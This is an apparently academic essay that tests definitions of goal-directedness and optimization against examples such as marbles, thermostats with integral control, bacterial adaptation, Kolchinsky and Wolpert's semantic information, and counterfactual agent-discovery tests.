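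Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system. We can change the ball's position or velocity and it will still end up at the bottom, though it won't if we turn it into a cube. A billiard table with moving balls doesn't count, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't count either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A ball in a valley with a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom is a stronger optimizing system than the ball alone. If someone puts a barrier in the ball's way, gravity can't get the ball past it, but a capable robot can lift it over. The robot also introduces new weaknesses, since changing a single bit of its memory could disable it.

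These comparisons measure *robustness* by how many dimensions we can perturb the system along, and how far along each, without changing its tendency to reach the target. A self-driving car might recover if someone moved it to another part of the road, but not if someone altered critical code in its computer.

Flint's program for finding the square root of two shows why the size of the displacement matters. The program minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$ with a step size of 0.001, so each step multiplies the estimate $x$ by $1.008-0.004x^2$. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still converges to the square root of two as long as the new value is between 0 and about 15.9. But −1 leads to the negative root, 0 never changes, and 30 grows in size without limit, switching sign at every step. Flint's claim that any number can serve as the starting estimate is therefore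 too broad.

The verdicts also depend on the choice of target. Billiard balls on a table with friction stop moving however we disturb them, so if the target is "all balls at rest", the table is an optimizing system. The verdict on the satellite conflicts with the essay's later use of it as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop that a system eventually settles into. The original verdict is better, because a limit cycle is isolated from other closed paths, while an ideal satellite has a continuous range of possible orbits and doesn't tend toward any particular one.

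### Why every ergodic process passes

A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant. The definition already requires the system to move toward the target from every state in the basin. A perturbation that leaves the system inside the basin puts it in one of those states, so it still moves toward the target. If a perturbation pushes the system outside the basin, the definition doesn't cover what happens next. Without the phrase, the definition describes an ordinary attractor from dynamical systems theory.

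The argument assumes only that what happens next depends on the present state, not on how the system got there. Displacing a system is then the same as restarting it from another state. Ergodicity already describes what happens from almost every starting state, so displacing the system gives no new information.

To prove this, suppose an ergodic system starts at $x$ and runs for $s$ steps, and someone then moves it to $y$. The average of a quantity $f$ over the first $n$ steps is

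$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{s-1}f(T^kx)+\sum_{k=0}^{n-s-1}f(T^ky)\right]$$

The first sum doesn't grow with $n$, so its contribution shrinks to zero. By Birkhoff's theorem, the rest approaches $\int f\,d\mu$ for almost every $y$. So the displacement doesn't change the long-run average. The same argument covers any finite number of displacements. If someone turns the weighted die to show a six a thousand times, the long-run share of sixes is still a quarter.

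The irrational rotation also passes, although it never corrects a displacement. If we push the rotating point forward by 0.3, it stays exactly 0.3 ahead of where it would have been, but it still spends a tenth of its time in each tenth of the circle. For this system the result holds from every starting point, without the usual exceptions of probability zero.

Flint's billiard table would also pass if it had no friction and were ergodic at each energy level. Moving a ball would change every later position of every ball, but not the share of time each ball spends in each half of the table. Flint rejected billiards because the final arrangement depends on each disturbance, but these long-run averages would not.

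A defender might say that the goal concerns the state at a late time rather than an average. The distribution of the state must then approach $\mu$ again after the displacement. The rotation fails this test because it preserves the displacement. But a mixing Markov chain with finitely many states passes by definition. If someone moves the chain to state $y$, its distribution $n$ steps later is row $y$ of $P^n$, and mixing means that every row approaches $\pi$ as $n$ grows. The thermostat chain and the weighted die therefore both pass.

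Birkhoff's theorem doesn't cover states outside the system's usual range, so we would learn something new if the system returned from one. A satellite, for example, may keep to a stable orbit but never return to it after a push.

Requiring recovery from unusual states excludes the rotation and the satellite, but it still admits too many systems, including those that troubled Nagel. A marble at rest in a bowl has a regime concentrated on a single point, and it returns to that point from anywhere in the bowl. A rock returns to its daily temperature cycle after an hour in an oven. In a finite Markov chain with only one invariant distribution, the long-run shares of time are the same from every starting state, including states that the chain leaves and never revisits.

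### What recovery excludes

The requirement does exclude systems with many separate regimes. If the rotating point jumps exactly a quarter of the circle at each step, a push of 0.1 permanently moves it to a different set of four spots. A push also permanently changes the width of a frictionless pendulum's swing, although Bedau includes this pendulum among the systems that return to equilibrium. It counts as recovering only if we define its goal as swinging at any width.

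Requiring recovery also limits the earlier move of dividing a non-ergodic process into ergodic parts and giving each part a goal. In the example of the two dice in the drawer, if the state includes which die is in use, swapping the dice is a state perturbation. The system doesn't return to the original die's regime after the swap, so neither die passes the recovery test. If we treat the choice of die as part of the laws, swapping the dice is not a state perturbation, and each die passes again.

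The same choice can make agents fail the test. The state of Flint's robot includes its memory, and a small change to that memory could give the robot a new target. Flint calls this property retargetability. It means the robot has many possible regimes, so if we required recovery from almost every displacement, the die would pass but the robot would not.

Flint avoids this result by requiring robustness along only some dimensions. That is reasonable for a robot whose job is to move a ball, not repair its own memory. But we choose the ball's position as the relevant dimension because we already know what the robot is for. We can't tell from the long-run distribution which displacements a system ought to correct.

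Recovery can also identify the wrong goal. If a thermostat is set to 20 but its sensor reads five degrees too low, the room will return to 25 after every disturbance. By the recovery test, the thermostat's goal is 25, although we would normally call it faulty. A missile that follows a decoy presents the opposite problem, which Tugby discusses as goal failure. The missile never reaches its target, but hitting the target was still its goal.

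Some recent accounts therefore treat recovery as only one part of pursuing a goal. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also require that an action begin in relation to the goal and end in a meaningful way, such as by succeeding or being coherently abandoned. A die thrown forever has no such beginning or end. But these conditions concern how a system organizes its actions, and a stationary distribution doesn't show when an action starts or stops.

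### Whether degrees answer the objection

Perhaps we should accept that marbles have goals, but only to a low degree. Tugby wonders why cybernetic theorists didn't say this, since they already held that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. A homing missile would then be far more goal-directed than a ball in a bowl. *Defining optimization*, which also accepts simple attractors as cases of optimization, suggests that people care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive.

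This reply is better than it may seem, because we learn something by measuring an object's temperature even though every object has one. If goal-directedness were a quantity like temperature, Nagel would have been wrong to conclude that a concept applying to nearly everything would be superfluous. The reply succeeds only if the scale ranks systems sensibly, with thermostats and animals well above dice and rocks.

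Ranking systems by how fast they return doesn't give this order, since the die recovers faster than the thermostat. Ranking them by how large a shock they can recover from doesn't give it either, since the die recovers from any change of face, while an animal dies if its temperature moves too far from normal.

The number of dimensions along which a system recovers is no better. In the earlier box of 100 gas particles, we can move any or all of the particles to the left side, and the expected excess there will halve about every 34 seconds. The box therefore recovers along 100 dimensions, and a liter of real air has about $10^{22}$ molecules. Another reader of Flint's essay noted that we can also make any system recover along as many dimensions as we like by adding variables that the dynamics resets to zero at every step.

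*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) suggests another possible scale. It equates goal-directed behavior with a loss of entropy, in which many initial states lead to a few final ones. We can conclude that a car drives itself, for example, only if it reaches its destination from many starting points and through different traffic. But Samengo accepts that even a trivial loss of entropy may be enough for an observer to attribute a goal. If we set the weighted die down with each face equally likely to be on top, the first throw reduces its entropy from 1.792 to 1.769 nats.

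The amount also depends on where we draw the system's border, since Maxwell's demon reduces entropy only if we leave its memory out of the system. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing such borders. Such a scale could still help us compare systems once we had fixed the borders, but we couldn't use it to determine which borders enclose something with a goal.

Flint's comparison of the ball with and without the robot produces the order we want, but it doesn't rely on displacing the ball. From any point in an ordinary valley, the ball reaches the bottom with or without the robot, and Flint gives both systems the same basin and target. The robot makes a difference only when someone adds a barrier. Because Flint's closed system includes the valley, adding the barrier counts as another change of configuration. If we instead treat the valley as the ball's surroundings, adding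 the barrier is a *parameter perturbation*, a change to the conditions under which the ball moves.

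## Second repair: the regime survives changes in the surroundings

Under the second repair, a system has a regime as its goal only if it keeps that regime, exactly or nearly, when its surroundings change. When the weather gets ten degrees colder, an unheated room eventually gets ten degrees colder on average, while a room with a good thermostat hardly changes. The cold weather is a parameter perturbation, like the barrier in the ball's valley.

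### Two rooms with identical records

Suppose the air outside an unheated room is at 20°C. The room's temperature $T$ drifts toward 20 at a rate of 1 per hour, and drafts and sunshine disturb it at random:

$$dT=-(T-20)\,dt+\sqrt{2}\,dW$$

Time is in hours, and $dW$ stands for white noise. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which also describes the bead on a spring. In the long run the temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a variance of 1, so it is between 18 and 22 degrees about 95% of the time.

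Another room has better insulation, with a leak rate of only 0.2 per hour, but the air outside it is at 10 degrees. Its heater has a set point of 22.5 degrees and a gain of 0.8, which means that it warms the room by 0.8 degrees per hour for each degree below the set point:

$$dT=0.2\,(10-T)\,dt+0.8\,(22.5-T)\,dt+\sqrt{2}\,dW$$

Above 22.5 degrees, about 0.6% of the time, the device has to cool the room instead. The constants in the drift add up to 2 + 18 = 20, and the remaining terms add up to $-T$, so the equation is the same as for the unheated room.

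An observer who sees only indoor temperatures can't tell the rooms apart, because any given record is as probable in one room as in the other. Pushing the temperature away from 20 degrees doesn't help, because on average both rooms return to it along the same curve, as the cooling rock and the room with a cooling device did.

The rooms' equations depend differently on the outside temperature $T_o$. The mean temperature is $T_o$ in the unheated room and $0.2\,T_o+18$ in the heated room. Each room's record, made in steady weather, gives its mean for a single value of $T_o$, and both means are 20. If the air outside each room becomes 10 degrees colder, the means fall to 10 and 18 respectively.

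We can also find the heater's set point by changing the outside temperature. The heated room matches the outside temperature only at 22.5 degrees, because the heater then has no effect on average. Under the regime definition, the room's goal was 20 degrees, although someone had set the dial to 22.5.

A patient observer could wait for the weather to change instead of intervening, but would have to record the outside temperature too.

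### Measuring sensitivity

The *sensitivity* of a long-run average $m$ to a parameter $\theta$ is the derivative $dm/d\theta$, or how far the average moves per unit change in the parameter. For a room with leak rate $a$ and heater gain $k$, the sensitivity of the mean temperature to the outside temperature is $a/(a+k)$, which is 1 for the unheated room and 0.2 for the heated one.

To cover the whole distribution, we can measure the relative entropy between the regimes before and after a small change $\delta$:

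$$D(p_{\theta+\delta}\,\|\,p_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,I(\theta)\,\delta^2$$

Here $I(\theta)$ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much we can learn about a parameter from a sample. In both rooms it is the square of the mean's sensitivity divided by the variance, which gives 1 and 0.04. Unlike the peak of a density, it doesn't depend on whether we record temperatures or their logarithms. It does depend on the units of the parameter, so to compare sensitivity to cold weather with sensitivity to a drafty window, we have to decide how many degrees of cold equal one open window.

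### Integral control

The heater in this example can't make the room completely insensitive to the weather. It gives off heat only while the room is below the set point, so the room must stay 2.5 degrees below it for the heater to replace the 2 degrees per hour that leak out. A gain ten times as large would reduce the sensitivity to about 0.024, but no finite gain would reduce it to zero.

*Integral control* does. The heater now also responds to the accumulated error $z$, and its set point is 20:

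$$dT=\big[0.2\,(T_o-T)+0.8\,(20-T)+z\big]dt+\sqrt{2}\,dW$$

$$dz=0.16\,(20-T)\,dt$$

If the system has reached a stationary regime, the average of $z$ is constant. The average of its rate of change, $0.16\,(20-\mathbb{E}[T])$, must then be zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=20$$

whatever the outside temperature is. The leak rate and the gain don't appear in the result either. The derivation requires a stationary regime to exist, and here it does, because any deviation in the averages is a combination of two terms that decay at rates of 0.2 and 0.8 per hour.

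The extra heat comes from $z$. Averaging the equation for $T$ shows that the average of $z$ is $0.2\,(20-T_o)$, so it rises from 2 to 4 when the outside temperature falls from 10 to 0. While $z$ adjusts, the expected room temperature dips to about 18.4 degrees in the first 2.3 hours, and after twelve hours it is within 0.3 degrees of 20.

The variance of $T$ is still exactly 1, because $T$ and $z$ are uncorrelated in the stationary regime. The unheated room, the heated room and the room with integral control therefore have the same temperature distribution, but their sensitivities to the weather are 1, 0.2 and 0.

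### The internal model principle

When the error is zero, $z$ keeps its value, so the heater can go on supplying any steady amount of heat. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) explains that, in control theory, the equation $\dot\theta=0$ is an *internal model* that can generate any constant signal. A regulator needs this model to cancel constant disturbances, and the model is often sufficient. The heater without memory had to be calibrated, because a set point of 22.5 gives an average of 20 only when the air outside is at 10.

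According to the *internal model principle*, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the classical theorem covers linear systems whose laws don't change with time, and that extending it to nonlinear systems requires further structural assumptions.

The class of disturbances makes a large difference. Suppose the outside temperature swings by 5 degrees on either side of 10 every day. With the original heater, the room's expected temperature swings by 0.97 degrees on either side of 20. Integral control reduces this only to 0.94 degrees, because an integrator can generate a constant but not a daily cycle. A controller would also need an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period to remove the swing completely.

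In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) restate the principle for systems that move among discrete states. A controller observes and acts on a plant, such as a room, while an environment that runs on its own disturbs the plant. They assume that the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there, and that the controller then runs without using its input. Under these assumptions the controller models the whole system, in the sense that we can work out the controller's next state from either its own present state or that of the whole system.

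To show that the controller models the environment in particular, control theorists also assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate. They also point out that if noise keeps disturbing the plant and the target includes a margin for error, the controller has to keep reacting, which violates the assumption that it stops using its input. The rooms here are noisy, so the correspondence between $z$ and the outside temperature holds only for averages.

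Ruffini's own theorem avoids these restrictions by using a weaker idea of a model. It treats the world and the regulator as programs, and measures a record's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A regulator is good if the world's output is simpler with the regulator on than with it off. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in bits, and let $M$ be the number of bits by which describing the world and the regulator together shortens the description, compared with describing them separately. For an observer who favors short programs, the probability of any pair of world and regulator, given the record, is at most a constant times $2^{M-\Delta}$. If switching the regulator on makes the output 100 bits simpler, a pair that shares only 60 bits has a probability of at most that constant times $2^{-40}$.

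The theorem supports the idea that effective regulators carry information about what they regulate. But it doesn't identify what a regulator is for, because a regulator can produce a simple record without succeeding. A room that stays at exactly 35 degrees has about as simple a record as one that stays at exactly 20.

### Holding an average steady inside a noisy cell

A cell contains few copies of some molecules, so their numbers fluctuate a great deal. Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, designed a set of reactions that performs integral control under these conditions. To regulate the number $X$ of some protein, they add two controller molecules, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$:

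- The cell makes $Z_1$ at a constant rate $\mu$.
- It makes $Z_2$ at the rate $\theta X$, so $Z_2$ serves as a measurement of the protein.
- When a $Z_1$ and a $Z_2$ meet, they can destroy each other.
- The remaining $Z_1$ speeds up a reaction that leads to more of the protein.

Mutual destruction removes one molecule of each kind, so it doesn't affect the difference $Z_1-Z_2$. The expected difference therefore changes at the rate

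$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[Z_1-Z_2]=\mu-\theta\,\mathbb{E}[X]$$

If the complete network is ergodic and its averages converge, the left side goes to zero and the mean of $X$ goes to $\mu/\theta$. The network's other reaction rates do not affect this limit. Biologists call this property *robust perfect adaptation*.

For a simple model of gene expression, Briat and colleagues prove that the network is ergodic for all positive reaction rates. They also simulated 8,000 cells and, after 25 seconds, doubled the rate at which each messenger molecule produces protein. The average number of proteins returned to its earlier value with the new controller, but not with one that responded only to the current number of proteins. Noise even helps, because some controller settings make the protein level oscillate forever in a noise-free version of the model, while the average over noisy cells always converges.

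The triviality objection rests on ergodicity, and so does the much more specific result here. All ergodic networks have stationary means, but most of those means depend on every reaction rate. Still, the controller fixes only the mean of $X$, not its whole distribution. Because it works by adding molecules, it can't lower the mean to a set point that the network would exceed on its own. The mean also remains fully sensitive to $\mu$ and $\theta$, so doubling $\mu$ doubles it.

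### Adaptation in bacteria

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by brief tumbles that turn it in a new direction. A rise in the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, makes it tumble less often. If the concentration then stays high, the tumbling frequency gradually returns to its earlier value. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, from biocircuits, explains that this return occurs across more than five orders of magnitude of attractant concentration.

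The enzyme CheR makes the cell's receptors more active by attaching methyl groups to them, and the enzyme CheB removes these groups. In a simple model, CheR always works at its maximum rate $V_R$, and CheB acts only on active receptors. The number of methyl groups stops changing when the two rates are equal:

$$V_R=V_B\,\frac{x}{K+x},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{K\,V_R}{V_B-V_R}$$

Here $x$ is the amount of active receptor, $V_B$ is CheB's maximum rate, and $K$ is the value of $x$ at which CheB works at half that rate. The attractant concentration doesn't appear in the formula, so receptor activity, and with it the tumbling frequency, always returns to the same level. The number of methyl groups has the same role as $z$ in the heater. If CheB also acted on inactive receptors, the cell wouldn't adapt exactly unless its enzyme levels happened to suit the particular change in concentration.

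In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues tested whether real cells need such fine-tuning. They deleted the gene for CheR, put it back in a form that they could control with a chemical, and varied the amount of CheR. They then added a saturating dose of aspartate and tracked the swimming cells on video. They defined precision as the steady tumbling frequency without aspartate divided by the frequency after adaptation to it, so exact adaptation gives a precision of 1. Ordinary cells scored 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.05. These are some of the values that biocircuits took from the published graphs:

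| CheR relative to normal | Precision | Adaptation time (minutes) | Tumbles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.13 | 22 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 5.7 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.65 |

Precision varied around 1 without a clear trend, while the adaptation time fell about twentyfold and the tumbling frequency more than tripled. Changing other proteins gave similar results. With twelve times the normal amount of CheB, cells tumbled about a third as often as usual, but their precision was 1.09.

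This is strong evidence that adaptation doesn't depend on fine-tuning, but the figures are averages over many cells. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* measured single cells and found that precision varied widely even among ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 40% of the mean. A steady population average therefore doesn't show that each cell holds its own activity steady.

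The experiment also shows why a robust regime may not be a goal. The tumbling frequency survives changes in aspartate but not changes in CheR, so if it were the bacterium's goal, adding CheR would change that goal. But strains with unusual tumbling frequencies and normal adaptation swim toward attractants about as well as ordinary cells. Mutants with only partial adaptation do so poorly, even when their usual tumbling frequency is close to normal. Adaptation keeps the cell's sensory system in its working range, which helps the cell reach food. If the bacterium has a goal, reaching food is a better candidate than maintaining a frequency of 0.44 tumbles per second.

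### Which changes count

No regime survives every change, since a fire would destroy any of the rooms, and every regime survives some changes, such as a new coat of paint. The repair therefore needs a list of relevant changes, and different lists give different results. All the rooms in this table start with an average of 20 degrees:

| Average temperature after the change | Unheated room | Heated room | Room with integral control |
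|---|---|---|---|
| Outside air 10 degrees colder | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Leak rate doubled | 20 | 18.3 | 20 |
| Set point 1 degree higher | (none) | 20.8 | 21 |

If we test the rooms by opening a window, which doubles the leak rate, the unheated room does better than the heated one. The air outside the unheated room is already at 20 degrees, so letting in more of it doesn't change the average. We could combine the tests by averaging the shift in mean temperature across a mixture of cold spells and open windows. If cold spells make up less than about 17% of the mixture, the unheated room gets the better score. Somebody has to choose the weights, which is the same problem we had with the reference measure.

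We want a thermostat to keep the room at the same temperature when the weather changes, but to change the temperature when someone turns the dial to a new set point. We would therefore leave the dial off the list of changes the regime must survive. That is sensible, but it requires us to decide in advance which parameter represents the goal.

Some very simple systems pass this test easily. The rotating point spends its time evenly around the circle for every irrational jump, so almost any change to its only parameter leaves its regime exactly the same. A die's frequencies don't depend on the weather. A defender could count only changes that would have shifted the regime if nothing had compensated for them, which would exclude changes in the weather for the die. But to apply this condition, we must know what would have happened without the compensation, and we can't learn that from sensitivity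 alone.

We also have to decide which feature of the regime should survive. In cold weather the mean temperature of the unheated room falls, but its variance stays at exactly 1. Opening a window reduces the variance of the room with integral control from 1 to about 0.83, though its mean stays at 20. If any stable feature were enough to establish a goal, the unheated room would have the goal of varying by a degree or so.

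Engineers can settle these questions because they know what they want a controller to do. Baltieri and colleagues quote the control theorist W. Murray Wonham, who called the environment in the internal model principle a "convenient fiction" for specifying the disturbances a controller must handle. For an organism, we could choose the changes its ancestors commonly faced. That choice is less arbitrary, but it depends on the organism's history, which we can't infer from its present regime.

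### Agents that would fail

A real heater has a maximum output. If the heater with integral control can add at most 3 degrees per hour, it can keep the room at most 15 degrees warmer than the outside air on average. When the outside air is at 0 degrees, the room averages no more than 15 degrees and the accumulated error $z$ grows without limit, so the full system has no invariant distribution. We would normally still call the heater a device for keeping the room at 20 degrees, but one that is too weak for the weather.

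A living thing's regime can be just as fragile. Koalas eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, so a disease that killed the trees would end the koalas' regime, while nearby rocks would continue to warm and cool much as before. If having a goal required a regime that survives such changes, the rocks would meet the requirement and the koalas would not.

An agent may also change its regime because it is good at pursuing its goal. Suppose two guards each split their time equally between a north gate and a south gate, and burglars then start coming only to the north gate. One guard moves there, while the other keeps to the old schedule. The second guard's regime survives the change, even though the first guard is the one protecting the building. We could instead require the rate of successful burglaries to stay steady, but we would choose that quantity only because we already know what guards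 are for.

### Warm ground, melting ice and a coil of wire

A defender could accept that some agents fail the test and still hold that any system that passes it has a goal. To check this, we can replace the heater with warm ground. Suppose a cellar exchanges heat with the outside air at a rate of 0.2 per hour, and with ground that a hot spring keeps at 22.5 degrees at a rate of 0.8 per hour. Its temperature follows

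$$dT=0.2\,(T_o-T)\,dt+0.8\,(22.5-T)\,dt+\sqrt{2}\,dW$$

The cellar's temperature follows the same equation as the heated room's at every outside temperature. If the air outside cools from 10 degrees to 0, the mean temperature in both drops from 20 to 18, and opening a window has the same effect on both. Yet the cellar has no thermometer, set point or heater. Nagel's independence condition was meant to exclude passive systems like this one. The ground also does as well as the heater by Ruffini's criterion, because disconnecting either one raises the standard deviation of the temperature from 1 to about 2.2 degrees, which makes the record harder to compress.

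Varying the ground's temperature as well distinguishes the cellar from the heated room only if we count the ground as part of the surroundings and the heater's dial as part of the system. Cooling the ground by 10 degrees cools the cellar by 8, and turning the dial down by 10 degrees also cools the room by 8. We classify the ground and the dial differently because we already know what heaters are.

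Requiring a sensitivity of exactly zero would exclude the cellar and the ordinary heater, and might also exclude most living cells. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell.

Some passive systems would still qualify. A well-stirred mixture of ice and water at normal pressure stays at 0°C as long as it contains both. Suppose the mixture contains a kilogram of ice and gains half a watt of heat for every degree the room is above 0°C. The ice lasts about 9.3 hours in a room at 20°C and about 6.2 hours in a room at 30°C, but the mixture stays at 0°C in both. In a freezer at −10°C, the water gives off heat as it gradually freezes, and the temperature again stays at 0°C until no liquid remains.

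An ice-water mixture stays at 0 degrees only while it has ice, just as an oil heater works only while it has fuel. If we let someone refill the heater's tank, we should let someone add ice, so the ice running out doesn't rule out 0 degrees as the mixture's long-run regime. Boiling water needs no refilling if a condenser returns all the steam to the pot, and it stays near 100 degrees whether the flame underneath is high or low.

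An electrical circuit can satisfy even the equations of integral control, with voltages in place of temperatures. In one such circuit, a resistor connects a capacitor to an outside voltage, which corresponds to the outside air. A second resistor and a superconducting coil, in parallel, connect the capacitor to a steady 20-volt source. The current in a coil changes at a rate proportional to the voltage across it, so the coil's current accumulates past errors as $z$ does. With suitable components, the capacitor's average voltage returns to 20 after any lasting change in the outside voltage, and the coil's current settles at a new value that depends on that voltage.

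The coil therefore contains an internal model of a constant disturbance in the same sense as the heater does. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a superconducting coil carries a steady current with no voltage drop, so in the long run the capacitor behaves as if it were wired directly to the source.

The heater measures the room's temperature and acts on the measurement, while the ground just exchanges heat with the cellar. Changing the weather can't reveal this difference, but we could reveal it by disconnecting the heater's thermometer and feeding the heater a constant reading of 20 degrees. The heater would then stop responding to the room. We couldn't do the same to the cellar, because its temperature doesn't depend on a measurement.

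## Counterfactual tests: cutting or rewiring the causal links

By disconnecting the heated room's thermometer, we learn that the room stays so close to 20 degrees because the heater responds to its temperature, which no temperature record can show. Several definitions of agency and meaning rely on experiments like this, which test for a goal by cutting or changing the causal links that might maintain a regime.

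### Scrambling a system's information about its surroundings

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, divide the world into a system and its environment, and look for the correlations between them that help the system keep existing. They measure existence with a *viability function*, which they choose to be the negative of the entropy of the system's state after some time τ. An organism can be alive in only a tiny share of the arrangements its atoms could take, about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ for an *E. coli* bacterium, according to an estimate they cite. If the entropy is high, the probability is spread over so many arrangements that little of it can fall on the living ones. Low entropy is therefore necessary for staying alive, but not sufficient.

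The test has four steps:

1. Take the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ of the system's state and the environment's state at the start.
2. Replace it with $p(x)\,p(y)$. Each state of the system and each state of the environment is as common as before, but the correlation between them is gone.
3. Run the same dynamics from both starting distributions for a time τ.
4. Subtract the second viability from the first. The result is the *viability value* of the information.

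Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble only part of the correlation to find out how much of it matters. They remove the system's information about some differences in the environment and keep the rest. The *semantic information* is the smallest amount of correlation, in bits, that can be kept without changing the system's viability.

Their example is a simulated agent in a row of five locations, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle with complete information about where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits. It moves toward its target, eats if it comes within one location of the food, and dies if it goes five steps without eating. Only 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are semantic, because the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle locations, so it gains nothing by distinguishing among them.

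After a full scrambling, the agent's target is independent of the food's location. The food is at one of the two ends in 40% of runs, and in 60% of those the agent heads for the wrong place or stays put, so it starves in about 24% of all runs. The model gives death 100 bits of entropy, because there are many more ways to be dead than alive. The expected loss is therefore roughly 24 bits, and the full calculation gives 22.1. In a variant where the agent moves away from its target, the same information has a value of −13.7 bits.

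A rock scores close to zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine swapping rocks between fields and waiting a year. The rocks crumble no faster, because their slow dynamics, rather than their correlations with particular fields, keep them intact. A hurricane also scores low over an hour, since any warm ocean under cool air will sustain it. The weighted die scores exactly zero because its throws are independent of everything around it, so there is no correlation to scramble. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if someone moves it to a random forest.

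This is a real advance on the regime definition, which treats the rock, the die and the bird alike.

### How the timescale and the boundary affect the score

The rock's low score depends on the year-long wait. Suppose half of a set of rocks lie in a field at 0°C and half in a field at 20°C, each rock at the temperature of its field. If we describe a rock by its temperature alone, the distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. We scatter the rocks between the fields at random and wait until those that changed fields are halfway to their new field's temperature. A quarter of the rocks are then at 0°C, half at 10°C and a quarter at 20°C, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The rock's information about its field therefore has a viability value of 0.5 bits, and all of that information counts as semantic. Eventually every rock matches its new field and the viability value returns to zero.

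Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist normally chooses the timescale, the starting distribution and the boundary of the system. They suggest that we might choose them more objectively by maximizing the semantic information or its value. For the rocks, this would favor a time soon after the swap, when they look most like agents.

If the system and environment together form a mixing Markov chain, the value of the initial correlation always falls to zero as τ grows, because the intact and scrambled versions approach the same invariant distribution. Scrambling the starting state of a mixing process therefore can't explain its long-run regime. The simulated agent's loss lasts much longer only because death in the model is almost irreversible.

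Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version avoids this problem by scrambling the flow of information from the environment at every step, which changes the dynamics. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies this version to a simulated forager with a sensor. Degrading the sensor's information did not affect the forager's survival up to a point, so the information lost up to that point was not semantic.

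The score depends on where the system's boundary is drawn as much as on the timescale. Suppose the system is the room and its heater, and the outside air stays at 10 degrees. The environment never varies, so nothing can be correlated with it, and the heated room scores zero, just as the unheated room does. The link that keeps the temperature steady is inside the system, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave such internal links to future work.

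We could extend the test by cutting the internal link. Disconnecting the thermometer raises the entropy of the room's temperature by about 1.16 bits, so the room would get a positive score. But the cellar would get the same score if we replaced the warm ground with a source that supplied a steady 2 degrees per hour. To tell the heater from the ground, we have to disconnect the thermometer in particular, so we must already know that one of them has a thermometer.

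### Survival as the built-in goal

A viability function specifies in advance what counts as success. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist supplies it from outside. They defend it as less arbitrary than a utility function because it applies to any physical system and because an agent has to keep existing to pursue almost any goal over time.

The defense is reasonable for most animals, but it fails for a homing missile, whose information about its target leads to its own destruction. If the missile works, this information has a negative viability value, as it does for the agent that moves away from food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret a negative value as a sign that a system takes the wrong actions given its information. That is true of the starving agent, but not of a missile that hits its target. The test correctly shows that information affects what happens to the missile,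 but it can't identify the missile's goal because it measures the value of information only by its effect on survival.

*A Matter of Time* (2026), a more recent theory of biological agency, makes the same assumption by defining goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance". This definition may describe organisms well, but using it as evidence that organisms aim to survive would be circular.

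Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider measuring viability by the relative entropy between the system's distribution and its equilibrium distribution. This would reverse the trivial kind of optimization, since a system would score higher by staying away from the distribution that a passive process approaches. They don't adopt this measure because an open system generally has no equilibrium distribution. For example, convection cells in a fluid heated from below settle into a steady state with a constant flow of heat.

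### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't assume survival. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

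Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It sets off left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The test then works as follows:

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Give each one a *mechanism variable*, which sets how it depends on the others. These are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the probability that the cheese is on the right.
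2. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and see whether the decision rule responds. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this will set off to the left. If the ice now usually carries the mouse the wrong way, it will learn to set off away from the cheese.
3. Cut the choice off from its effects, for instance by putting the mouse on a random square whichever way it sets off. If its rule no longer responds to where the cheese is, the mouse had been responding because of what its choice would bring about.
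4. Separate ends from means. If the mouse gets the cheese equally often on either side, it has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position was only a means. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so the cheese is the end.

The third step deals with the marble in a bowl. The marble takes a different path if we tilt the bowl, but it would follow the slope even if its path had no further effects.

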